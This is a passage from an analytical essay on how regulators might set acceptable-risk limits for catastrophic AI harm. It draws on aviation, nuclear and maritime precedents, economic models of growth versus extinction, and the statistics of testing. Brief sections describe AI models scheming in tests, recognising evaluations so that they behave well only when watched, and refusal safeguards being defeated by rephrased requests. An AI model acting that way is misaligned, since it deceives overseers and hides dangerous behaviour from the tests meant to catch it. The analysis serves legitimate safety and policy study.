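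A pollster could adapt the 1978 method by asking people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how many times less likely it would have to be for them to accept the risk. Someone who answered 10% and "100 times" would accept a 0.1% risk. The answers would be only rough estimates of the risk people would accept, because people find very small probabilities hard to judge.

### Deaths per dollar of benefit

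Maritime regulators allow for benefits more mechanically. According to Koessler and colleagues, they calculate how much economic benefit society requires for each expected death. They take this ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, using airline revenue to measure the benefit. They then apply it to shipping.

Suppose that each year airlines earn $1 trillion and 300 people die in crashes, a ratio of 0.3 deaths per billion dollars. At the same ratio, a shipping business with annual revenue of $10 billion would be allowed to cause an average of three deaths per year. Doubling the revenue would double this allowance, whereas under Starr's third-power rule it would multiply the allowance by eight.

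An AI industry with revenue of $200 billion would be allowed 60 deaths per year. If extinction were its only danger, this limit would correspond to an extinction probability of about 1 in 130 million per year, given a population of 8 billion. Reversing the calculation gives the revenue that would justify each estimate of AI risk.

| Estimate of extinction risk | Expected deaths per year | Revenue needed at the aviation ratio |
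|---|---|---|
| 1 in 95 per year (Hubinger's minimum) | 84 million | about 2,500 times the world's economic output |
| 1 in 19,500 per year (superforecasters) | 410,000 | about 12 times the world's economic output |

Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that many of these benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never appear in a company's accounts. A developer that gives a model away earns nothing from it, however useful it is. Revenue can also overstate the benefits, since a company may earn money by taking customers from a rival or by selling to fraudsters.

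Airline revenue also understates benefits, because many passengers would pay more than their fare. The comparison is therefore wrong only to the extent that revenue understates AI's benefits more than aviation's. Even if it understated them ten times as much, AI revenue would still have to exceed the size of the world economy to justify the risk the superforecasters estimate. Under this method, even that relatively low risk is hard to justify unless AI transforms the economy.

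### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI may increase growth and may also cause extinction. Jones began with a rough calculation, out of curiosity, and was surprised by the result, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where Jones is a senior fellow.

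An imaginary planner acting for everyone chooses how many years to use AI. As a summary by the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) explains, each year of use raises consumption but also adds to the probability of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being that people get from their consumption:

e^(−*δT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*))

*T* is the number of years, *g* is the growth rate that AI makes possible, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, and *u* converts consumption into well-being. Consumption starts at 1 and does not grow without AI. Jones's main example assumes that growth is 10% per year, that the extinction risk is 1% per year (almost the same as Hubinger's minimum), and that people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption.

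As people become richer, another 10% of consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* years of consumption, which is ten years in this example. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. If the risk-aversion parameter is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being has an upper limit.

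| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Highest risk that unlimited wealth could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% | 7.7% |

The planner in the first row accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies, for an increase in expected well-being of only about 12%. The more cautious planners stop using AI within a few years. But while they use it, all three accept a risk of 1% per year, which is 100 times the British upper limit for members of the public.

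The result also depends heavily on the other inputs. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, none of the planners would use AI at all, because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption. In general, planners would use AI only if it added at least six percentage points of growth for each percentage point of yearly risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 19,500 per year, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 would use AI for 56 years and accept a total risk of about 0.3%.

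Growiec and Prettner build on this model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They cite estimates that put most people's risk aversion above 1, and find that a planner with such preferences would pay large sums to reduce the risk of extinction. If nobody could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop transformative AI (AI that does every economically valuable task better than people). They warn that economists measure risk aversion partly from how people spread their spending over time, and that this may reveal little about people's attitude to extinction.

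The value placed on a year of life has a similar weakness. Economists often estimate it from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, the same kind of evidence that caused problems for Starr. By this method, a worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death values their life at $10 million, but they would probably not accept certain death for that sum. Jones's first planner uses values from small risks like this to justify a risk of 33%.

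### Longer lives

Jones finds that even cautious people should accept much more risk from AI if it would make them live longer, because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, need not lose value as people get richer.

Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each future year 1% less than the one before. If their consumption never changes, the rest of their lives is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present well-being. If AI halves the death rate, the figure rises to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01), or about 67. They should then accept a one-off risk of death of up to 25%, since a 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain. If they don't discount the future, they should accept up to 50%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also relies on a lower death rate as the benefit when he compares AI development with risky surgery.

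This calculation assumes that AI would halve the death rate and that people could not get the same medical advances more safely. If waiting is possible, considering only the choice between having AI now and never having it overstates the acceptable risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the original code had kept it from finding the best choices, and that after the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

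Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million deaths that AI could have postponed. If the delay also reduced the probability that AI kills everyone from 10% to 5%, it would prevent 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. On these invented figures, waiting is slightly better, but a smaller reduction in risk or a larger medical benefit could make it worse.

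### People who gain nothing, never agreed or are not yet born

A planner who maximises average well-being can impose a risk on people who get nothing in return. Suppose that AI would raise well-being from 6 units to 10, as it does for Jones's least cautious planner. If everyone gained, a one-off extinction risk of up to 40% would leave average well-being no lower than before. If only one person in ten gained, the average would rise only to 6.4, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 6%. The nine in ten who gained nothing would be worse off at any risk above zero.

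Growiec and Prettner describe a rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that counts only the well-being of the worst-off person. Under that rule, no extinction risk is acceptable unless the benefits reach everyone. A government could meet this condition by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds, so whether the rule allows any extinction risk depends partly on who gets the money. The model assumes a planner who shares consumption automatically, but AI companies don't have to share their gains.

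Sharing the benefits would not mean that people had consented to the risk in the way patients do when they take a dangerous drug. A supporter of Jones's approach could reply that asking eight billion people is impossible and that governments impose smaller risks without asking each citizen. In a democracy, though, citizens can vote out a government that imposes those risks.

Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company executives will make the decision on transformative AI. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may make them feel forced to proceed. In Jones's example, replacing a planner whose risk aversion is 2 with one whose risk aversion is 1 raises the risk accepted on everyone else's behalf from 4.4% to 33%.

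According to Khlaaf and West, Starr held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. They object that AI companies are deciding for themselves how much risk the public should bear. Their objection is to who decides, so it would apply even if a company chose a very low risk limit.

People may also judge a risk to humanity differently from a risk to themselves. Growiec and Prettner suggest we may accept more risk of our own deaths than of extinction because our children and communities can outlive us. Jones's calculation treats a 1% chance that everyone dies the same as each person facing a separate 1% chance of death. Someone who thinks extinction is worse should therefore accept less risk than the table allows.

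Counting future generations makes waiting look much better, even though they too would benefit from faster growth and better medicine. If humanity went extinct, they would never live. In the example of the ten-year wait, people now alive might lose the medical benefit, whereas people born a century later would get it either way if humanity survived.

Whether the benefits of faster growth can outweigh extinction depends on the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner note that if the future is not discounted at all, a path on which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so no finite benefit could justify a path that ends in extinction. With any positive discount rate, faster growth soon can in principle outweigh extinction later.

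### ALARP when the loss seems unlimited

A limit that allows for benefits still leaves the question of which precautions a developer must take below it. In Britain the answer is ALARP. Written as a formula, its test of gross disproportion lets an operator refuse a precaution only if

cost > *k* × (reduction in probability) × (size of the loss)

where *k*, the weighting towards safety, is greater than 1.

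ALARP works well when the loss is limited. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, applied it to a machine-learning model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. An inspector costs £350 per image, and a missed defect may cause a leak or rupture, with an average loss of up to about £100,000. They compared full inspection, full automation and a hybrid in which the model refers the most serious suspected defects to an inspector. If all the defects were cracks, the hybrid would be the best choice overall as long as more than about 87% of the welds were sound.

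That result depends on the loss from a failure being finite. The paper assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, so if a failure were infinitely bad, full inspection would be the best option whatever it cost. If a failure were infinitely bad and inspectors sometimes missed a crack, all three options would have an infinite expected loss and the method could not rank them.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss this difficulty in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which concerns safety cases for advanced AI. They observe that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may decide to deploy once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

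This only works if the loss is finite. An infinite loss multiplied by any reduction in probability is still infinite, so no precaution could cost too much, and a developer would have to keep adding precautions forever or not deploy. Even refusing to deploy might not satisfy the rule, since AI could conceivably prevent an extinction from some other cause. ALARP therefore still requires putting a value on extinction.

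If each of 8 billion lives is valued at £2 million, as in the earlier chemical plant example, extinction would be a loss of £16,000 trillion. Reducing its probability by 1 in a million is then worth £16 billion, or £160 billion if *k* is 10. Suppose a developer with revenue of £50 billion per year could achieve that reduction by delaying a model for a month of further testing. The delay would cost about £4 billion in revenue, so ALARP would require it even without weighting towards safety. Reducing the probability by 1 in a billion would be worth only £16 million, so the developer could reasonably refuse a month's delay.

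Counting future people brings back much of the original problem. If extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, and each counts as much as a present one, reducing the risk by 1 in a million is worth about £200 trillion. That is more than twice the world's yearly output, so almost any precaution would pass the test.

Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and developers to record every step taken to reduce it. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced the rate of scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages measure behaviour in tests, not the probability of a catastrophe. Under ALARP, the developer could not treat the remaining scheming as acceptable without identifying the next precaution and showing that it would cost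 grossly more than it was worth.

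## Checking whether the probabilities rest on comparable evidence

The scheming rates from OpenAI and Apollo Research are frequencies, which researchers measured by running tests many times and counting the failures. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Both are percentages, so readers can easily mistake them for the same kind of number, and industry figures include two more kinds.

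### Four kinds of probability

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved rate | How often failures have happened in operation | Five fatal airline accidents in 80 million flight hours |
| Design target | The failure probability a system is supposed to meet | One in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition |
| Model output | A probability calculated by combining estimates for the steps of an accident | A reactor's estimated core damage frequency |
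| Degree of belief | How likely a person thinks an event is | Hubinger's 10% |

Regulators routinely compare a model output with a design target to decide whether a design is safe enough to approve. Once the system is in use, they can compare its achieved rate with the target to see whether the system met it, or with the model output to see whether the model was accurate.

A degree of belief can also be compared with a target. Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times the British limit for members of the public, so AI development fails the British test if Hubinger is right. But no regulator would license or reject a reactor based on one engineer's overall impression of its safety.

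Comparing one industry's target with another's achieved rate is misleading. Suppose an AI company announced a target of 1 in a million per year for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. That target would be about a third of an airline passenger's actual risk of dying in a crash, but announcing it would not show that the company was meeting it.

These probabilities also differ in what they cover. An achieved rate includes every cause of failure, even those nobody foresaw. The target for aircraft systems excludes pilots' mistakes and sabotage, and a model output excludes whatever the modellers did not think of. A degree of belief can cover everything, including people's doubts about their own reasoning. Hubinger's estimate is a degree of belief, so its coverage is the most similar to that of an achieved rate, although the evidence behind it is the least similar.

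### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure probability per trial is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually rule out any value of *p* that would make their result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, they need about 3 billion hours without one, or 342,000 years on a single machine.

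Even a large fleet cannot provide that much evidence. The 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example fly a total of 60 million hours before they retire. If a particular failure never happened in that time, we could conclude only that its rate was below 1 in 20 million per hour, a bound 50 times the limit.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, applies this kind of reasoning to flight software that should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run a program that just met this standard for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed. With ten copies running at once, they would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies, about 114 years.

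Programmers could also try fixing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement, but this can take too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-examined, removing the first six faults cut the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

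Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that somebody with no prior opinion of a program, after seeing it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. By the same calculation, a program that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only about a 0.1% chance of lasting a further million. Anyone much more confident than that must be relying on evidence other than the test.

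### Redundant programs

Engineers make hardware very reliable by combining several parts that are unlikely to fail together. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs.

But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Their programs were unreliable enough for shared failures to appear, but Butler and Finelli point out that testers would probably never see them in very reliable programs. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would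 probably reveal no shared failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

If an AI company multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards to get a very small probability, that figure rests almost entirely on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

### How aviation approves software

Airliners depend on software that nobody can test thoroughly enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, so aviation authorities do not ask for a software failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the certification guidance of the time, which set no numerical requirements for software errors because the available methods did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar wording from another software standard. As Littlewood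 and Strigini describe it, the one-in-a-billion limit excludes software faults.

Authorities instead give developers rules for specifying, writing, checking and documenting the software. Engineers keep critical functions simple and separate from the rest, and add backups. They also prefer to change a trusted design in small steps, leaving each version in service long enough to build up a record. Littlewood and Strigini consider all of this good practice, but not enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate. They note that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone claim that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 30,000 failure-free trials, and the plant then needs other protection to reach the level of safety required.

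### The 737 MAX

Changing a trusted design in small steps can also go wrong. The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s. It had larger engines, so Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle like earlier versions. MCAS could push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. It therefore classed a mistaken activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one. The FAA's guidance allows a major failure once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. It also allows a single fault to cause a major failure, so MCAS could depend on one sensor.

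Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that the crews had not reacted as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had used a simulator to test pilots' reactions to the unwanted nose-down movement, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

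Even if the MAX fleet had flown 2 million hours by then, which is probably too high, two crashes would be one per million hours, or 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. A more precise estimate of the sensor's failure rate would not have prevented this, because the choice of limit rested on a mistaken assumption about pilots.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power is a useful precedent for AI because engineers in the early 1970s had to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened at an American commercial plant. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). American plants of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the 3/*n* rule showed only that the meltdown rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.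 Rasmussen's team estimated the rate at about 1 in 20,000, roughly 300 times lower, and thought this was accurate to within a factor of five.

The NRC then asked seven experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were certain its margin of error was too small. The study's team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed.

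One calculation shows how a tiny probability can come from an arbitrary choice. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. One rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion times. If instead one failure in a hundred affected all the rods, they would fail together once in a million times. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in 2 million, 500 times higher.

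The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study did not object to expert opinion as such. They noted that racecourse odds are also opinions, and match the results remarkably well over time because the people who set them have seen many races. The study used opinion for individual steps, often from engineers who knew the equipment, and nobody guessed the overall probability of a meltdown. The reviewers thought opinion could lead to very large errors only where there was no experience, such as with the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. They also complained that the study did not clearly label which numbers were measurements, model results or opinions.

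Other specialists thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, although it agreed that the margin of error was too small.

The NRC accepted the Lewis review and told its staff to be cautious with such calculations. About two months later, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. According to an NRC history, Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. The study was therefore useful in showing what could go wrong, whether or not its overall risk estimate was right.

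### Estimates against the accident record

The world's nuclear power plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have caused severe core damage at large commercial plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Some counts also include partial melting at a few early reactors. At the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, one would expect a single accident, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. At the NRC's working figure of 1 in 10,000, one would expect two, and the chance of three or more rises to about 32%. The record suggests, but does not prove, that the 1975 estimate was too low for the world's reactors.

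The result is less favourable if each reactor is counted separately, because three cores melted at Fukushima. Five damaged cores in 20,000 reactor-years is 1 in 4,000, at the edge of the study's margin of error. The same earthquake and tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so they are not independent cases. Lewis and colleagues had criticised the study's treatment of both earthquakes and failures with a common cause.

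This test is imperfect because the 1975 estimate covered American designs and Chernobyl was a very different reactor. But it shows how long such checks take. After half a century, the operating record is probably long enough to reveal a tenfold error in the core damage estimate, but not a twofold one.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A model output is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

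P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total is

(1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1.001 in a million

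The risk is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so a smaller calculated figure would hardly reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. With the same allowance for error, that figure would also become about one in a million.

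A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists also make serious mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations.

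One group put the risk of catastrophe from the Brookhaven collider below 1 in 500 million per year of operation, or 1 in 50 million over ten years. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone able to consider the question must be living on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Two researchers corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their estimate was even lower than the original.

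Errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true figure can't be much lower. Ord and colleagues' argument might itself be wrong, but they reply that even if there were a 90% chance that one should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in 10 million.

One suggested remedy is to use several independent arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But people with the same training and assumptions may make the same mistake in both arguments, as programmers do.

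The chance that a safety case is flawed limits how low a risk an AI developer could credibly claim. Suppose a company's safety case concludes that its model has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of killing everyone. In a young field, a reader might reasonably allow a 1 in 100 chance that the case is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per year if it is. The risk is then about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is the British upper limit for members of the public. It would be practically impossible to show by argument that a model meets the limit of 1.25 in a trillion per year from HSE's extended line.

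High estimates are much less sensitive to a small chance of error. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind a 10% estimate was wrong, the corrected figure would be between 9.99% and 10.09%, however high or low the risk was if the reasoning was wrong. Many people think Hubinger's reasoning is far more likely to be wrong than that. But to bring the risk down to 0.1% per decade, roughly the British limit, they would have to be 99% sure it was wrong and think there was no risk if it was.

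### The evidence on AI

AI companies have no achieved rate for the catastrophe in question. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without an extinction show, at the 95% level, only that the yearly risk was below about 53%. (This figure uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is inaccurate for small *n*.) Even that overstates the evidence, because anyone alive to check the record would find no extinction, however high the risk had been.

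Modelled risk estimates for AI are also weaker than those for reactors. Rasmussen's team had failure records for valves and pumps, while AI companies "have benchmarks", in the words of the engineer writing for MIRI. Jackson and colleagues adapt nuclear risk assessment to AI with a method that gives broad bands of risk, with the assumptions written down, instead of single probabilities. Lewis and colleagues similarly preferred upper and lower bounds to a single figure when data were scarce.

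Any such model must also include the important ways a system could cause harm. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no list of accidents can be complete, but wanted analysts to show that the accidents they left out added little to the risk. AI developers are a long way from showing this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not even systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

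Developers can still learn a good deal about frequent, minor failures by running a model millions of times, but the results are hard to apply to the next model. Airlines fly much the same aircraft for decades, whereas an AI company may replace its model within months, and the new one can behave differently. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for a method that has worked *n* times out of *n*: somebody with no prior opinion should put the chance that it works next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this rule, a company that had released ten models safely would have a 92% chance of releasing the eleventh safely. Even that figure assumes the eleventh resembles the others, and a much more capable model may not.

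Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if few of its parts interact and the interactions are simple to model. Large neural networks are very far from meeting these conditions, because billions of numbers jointly determine each output.

AI models can also recognise tests, which undermines the 3/*n* rule's assumption that a system behaves the same way in trials as in operation. An aircraft sensor's reliability does not depend on whether it is being inspected. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in February 2026, warned that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

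If a developer runs 30,000 trials and sees no misbehaviour, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. But if the model recognises 99% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 trials provide evidence about real use, and the bound is 1 in 100. Such a model could misbehave once in 1,000 real tasks and still have a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 trials. The developer cannot easily correct for this without knowing which tests the model recognised, and the model's output may not show that.

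### Too weak to compare, or a reason to stop

The evidence from nuclear power partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject estimates of extinction risk as too unreliable to guide policy. Lewis and colleagues trusted expert opinion where the experts had relevant experience, but nobody has experience of superintelligent AI. A statement that the risk from AI is 10,000 times over some limit therefore rests on somebody's opinion and is much less certain than it sounds.

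*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes the opposite view, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large set of trials to rely on either. The paper argues that their evidence differs from the evidence on AI only in degree, and that decision-makers have to use rough expert judgements whenever they cannot avoid a choice. Continuing to build AI is also a choice. This is a persuasive reason to consider the estimates, but the difference in degree is large, because the Challenger engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights.

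Weak evidence is a problem for low estimates as well as high ones. Someone who dismisses Hubinger's 10% as guesswork has no better grounds for a figure of 1 in a million. Rejecting all the estimates leaves the risk unknown, which will not satisfy a regulator who needs to know that it is below a limit.

The engineer writing for MIRI goes further, arguing that AI companies should not build superintelligence until they can guarantee its safety to the required level of confidence, because companies in mature industries do not start an operation without that guarantee. This would put the burden of proof on developers to show that the risk is low. Nuclear and drug regulators already require this of companies.

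Aviation is an exception to the rule. Authorities let airliners fly with software whose failure rate nobody could demonstrate, and flying became very safe. But they had substitutes for the missing number, and most of these are weak or absent for advanced AI. Engineers write flight software to a specification and can inspect it, whereas developers train a model without specifying how it will reach its answers. After a crash, investigators can also find the cause and authorities can require fixes to other aircraft, as they did with the 737 MAX, but an AI catastrophe might not leave people able to correct the mistake.

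A further objection is that requiring proof of safety before acting would rule out every action. Ord and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that nobody can prove dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. But researchers have described ways in which superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Stopping its development has downsides too, such as deaths that better medicine might have prevented, but these do not obviously cancel out the risk.

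A lack of evidence is a strong reason to stop only when a plausible failure could be irreversible and the developer has nothing to substitute for a record of safe operation. Training a system far more capable than any before it comes much closer to meeting both conditions than everyday use of an existing chatbot does, because people can count and correct the chatbot's common failures.

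## Turning a comparison into a limit for AI developers

A developer has to decide whether to release a finished model, even with only a rough estimate of its risk. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a risk threshold could help. The direct way is to compare the model's estimated risk with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Most high-hazard industries use their thresholds this way.

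A developer can use the risk threshold indirectly, to decide in advance which model abilities should trigger which safeguards. It then tests each new model for those abilities, without having to estimate the risk again each time. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge whether reactors need a proposed new rule.

### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern harm itself. Companies that set capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that is. The resulting threshold may be too strict if, for example, few criminals can get access to the model. Two capability thresholds may also allow very different amounts of risk. A company could accept ten times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons, and would notice only if it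 measured both in the same unit.

Koessler and colleagues also want companies to set the limit before they know a model's estimated risk. A company that has already paid to train a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. Setting the limit in advance removes that temptation but creates a new one to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it, which makes it harder for any one of them to influence the overall estimate. Regulators may still have to make their own estimates.

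The strongest objection to such a limit is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Another is that a general-purpose model has countless effects, many of which its developer cannot foresee or fairly be blamed for. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem and do not hold people liable for everything they cause. A regulator could likewise apply the limit only to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company can be held accountable. Setting a limit also requires hard moral judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations, but companies already make those judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

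Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without settling them. A company whose risk estimate exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission outside tests, rather than automatically cancel the release. It could also keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggested was too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is sensible when an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it also gives the company an excuse to disregard inconvenient results. The advice would work better if someone outside the company had to approve exceptions.

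### From a limit to a safeguard

Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 1 in 100,000 per year to the probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people. HSE's extended line gives this figure for 1,000 deaths. The other numbers in this example are invented.

The next step is a risk model in which ten groups with basic scientific training try to carry out such an attack each year. Each group has to obtain a pathogen, grow enough of it and release it effectively. Without AI, a group has a 1% chance of success at each step, so its overall chance is 1 in a million, and the chance that any of the ten succeeds in a given year is about 1 in 100,000. The limit allows the AI model to add another 1 in 100,000, so the AI model reaches the limit when it doubles each group's chance of success.

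That doubling is the capability threshold. A model can reach it by raising the success rate from 1% to 2% on one step alone, or from 1% to about 1.26% on each of the three steps, because the improvements multiply.

The developer now tests a new model and finds that, without safeguards, it would raise the success rate to 3% at every step. Each group's chance of success would become 27 in a million, and the added risk from all ten groups would be 26 in 100,000 per year, 26 times the limit. The safeguards therefore have to keep about 96% of the groups from getting this help.

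Each step of this calculation can go wrong. To reliably distinguish a 2% success rate from 1%, the developer would need more than 2,000 volunteers working with the model and as many working without it, all using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Most developers would use an easier test, such as questions about laboratory work, and guess how the scores relate to real attacks. If 30 groups attempted an attack instead of ten, the safeguards would have to stop almost 99% of them. A limit on harm in the first 12 months would also not cover harm from a weapon that took several years to develop.

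Refusing 96% of dangerous requests is also much weaker than stopping 96% of the groups that make them, because a group can rephrase its request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of getting through, a group that tried 30 times would have a 71% chance of at least one success. Safeguards can also be off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had reached in February.

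### What companies have published

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The companies could base these thresholds on model capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and most have relied on capabilities.

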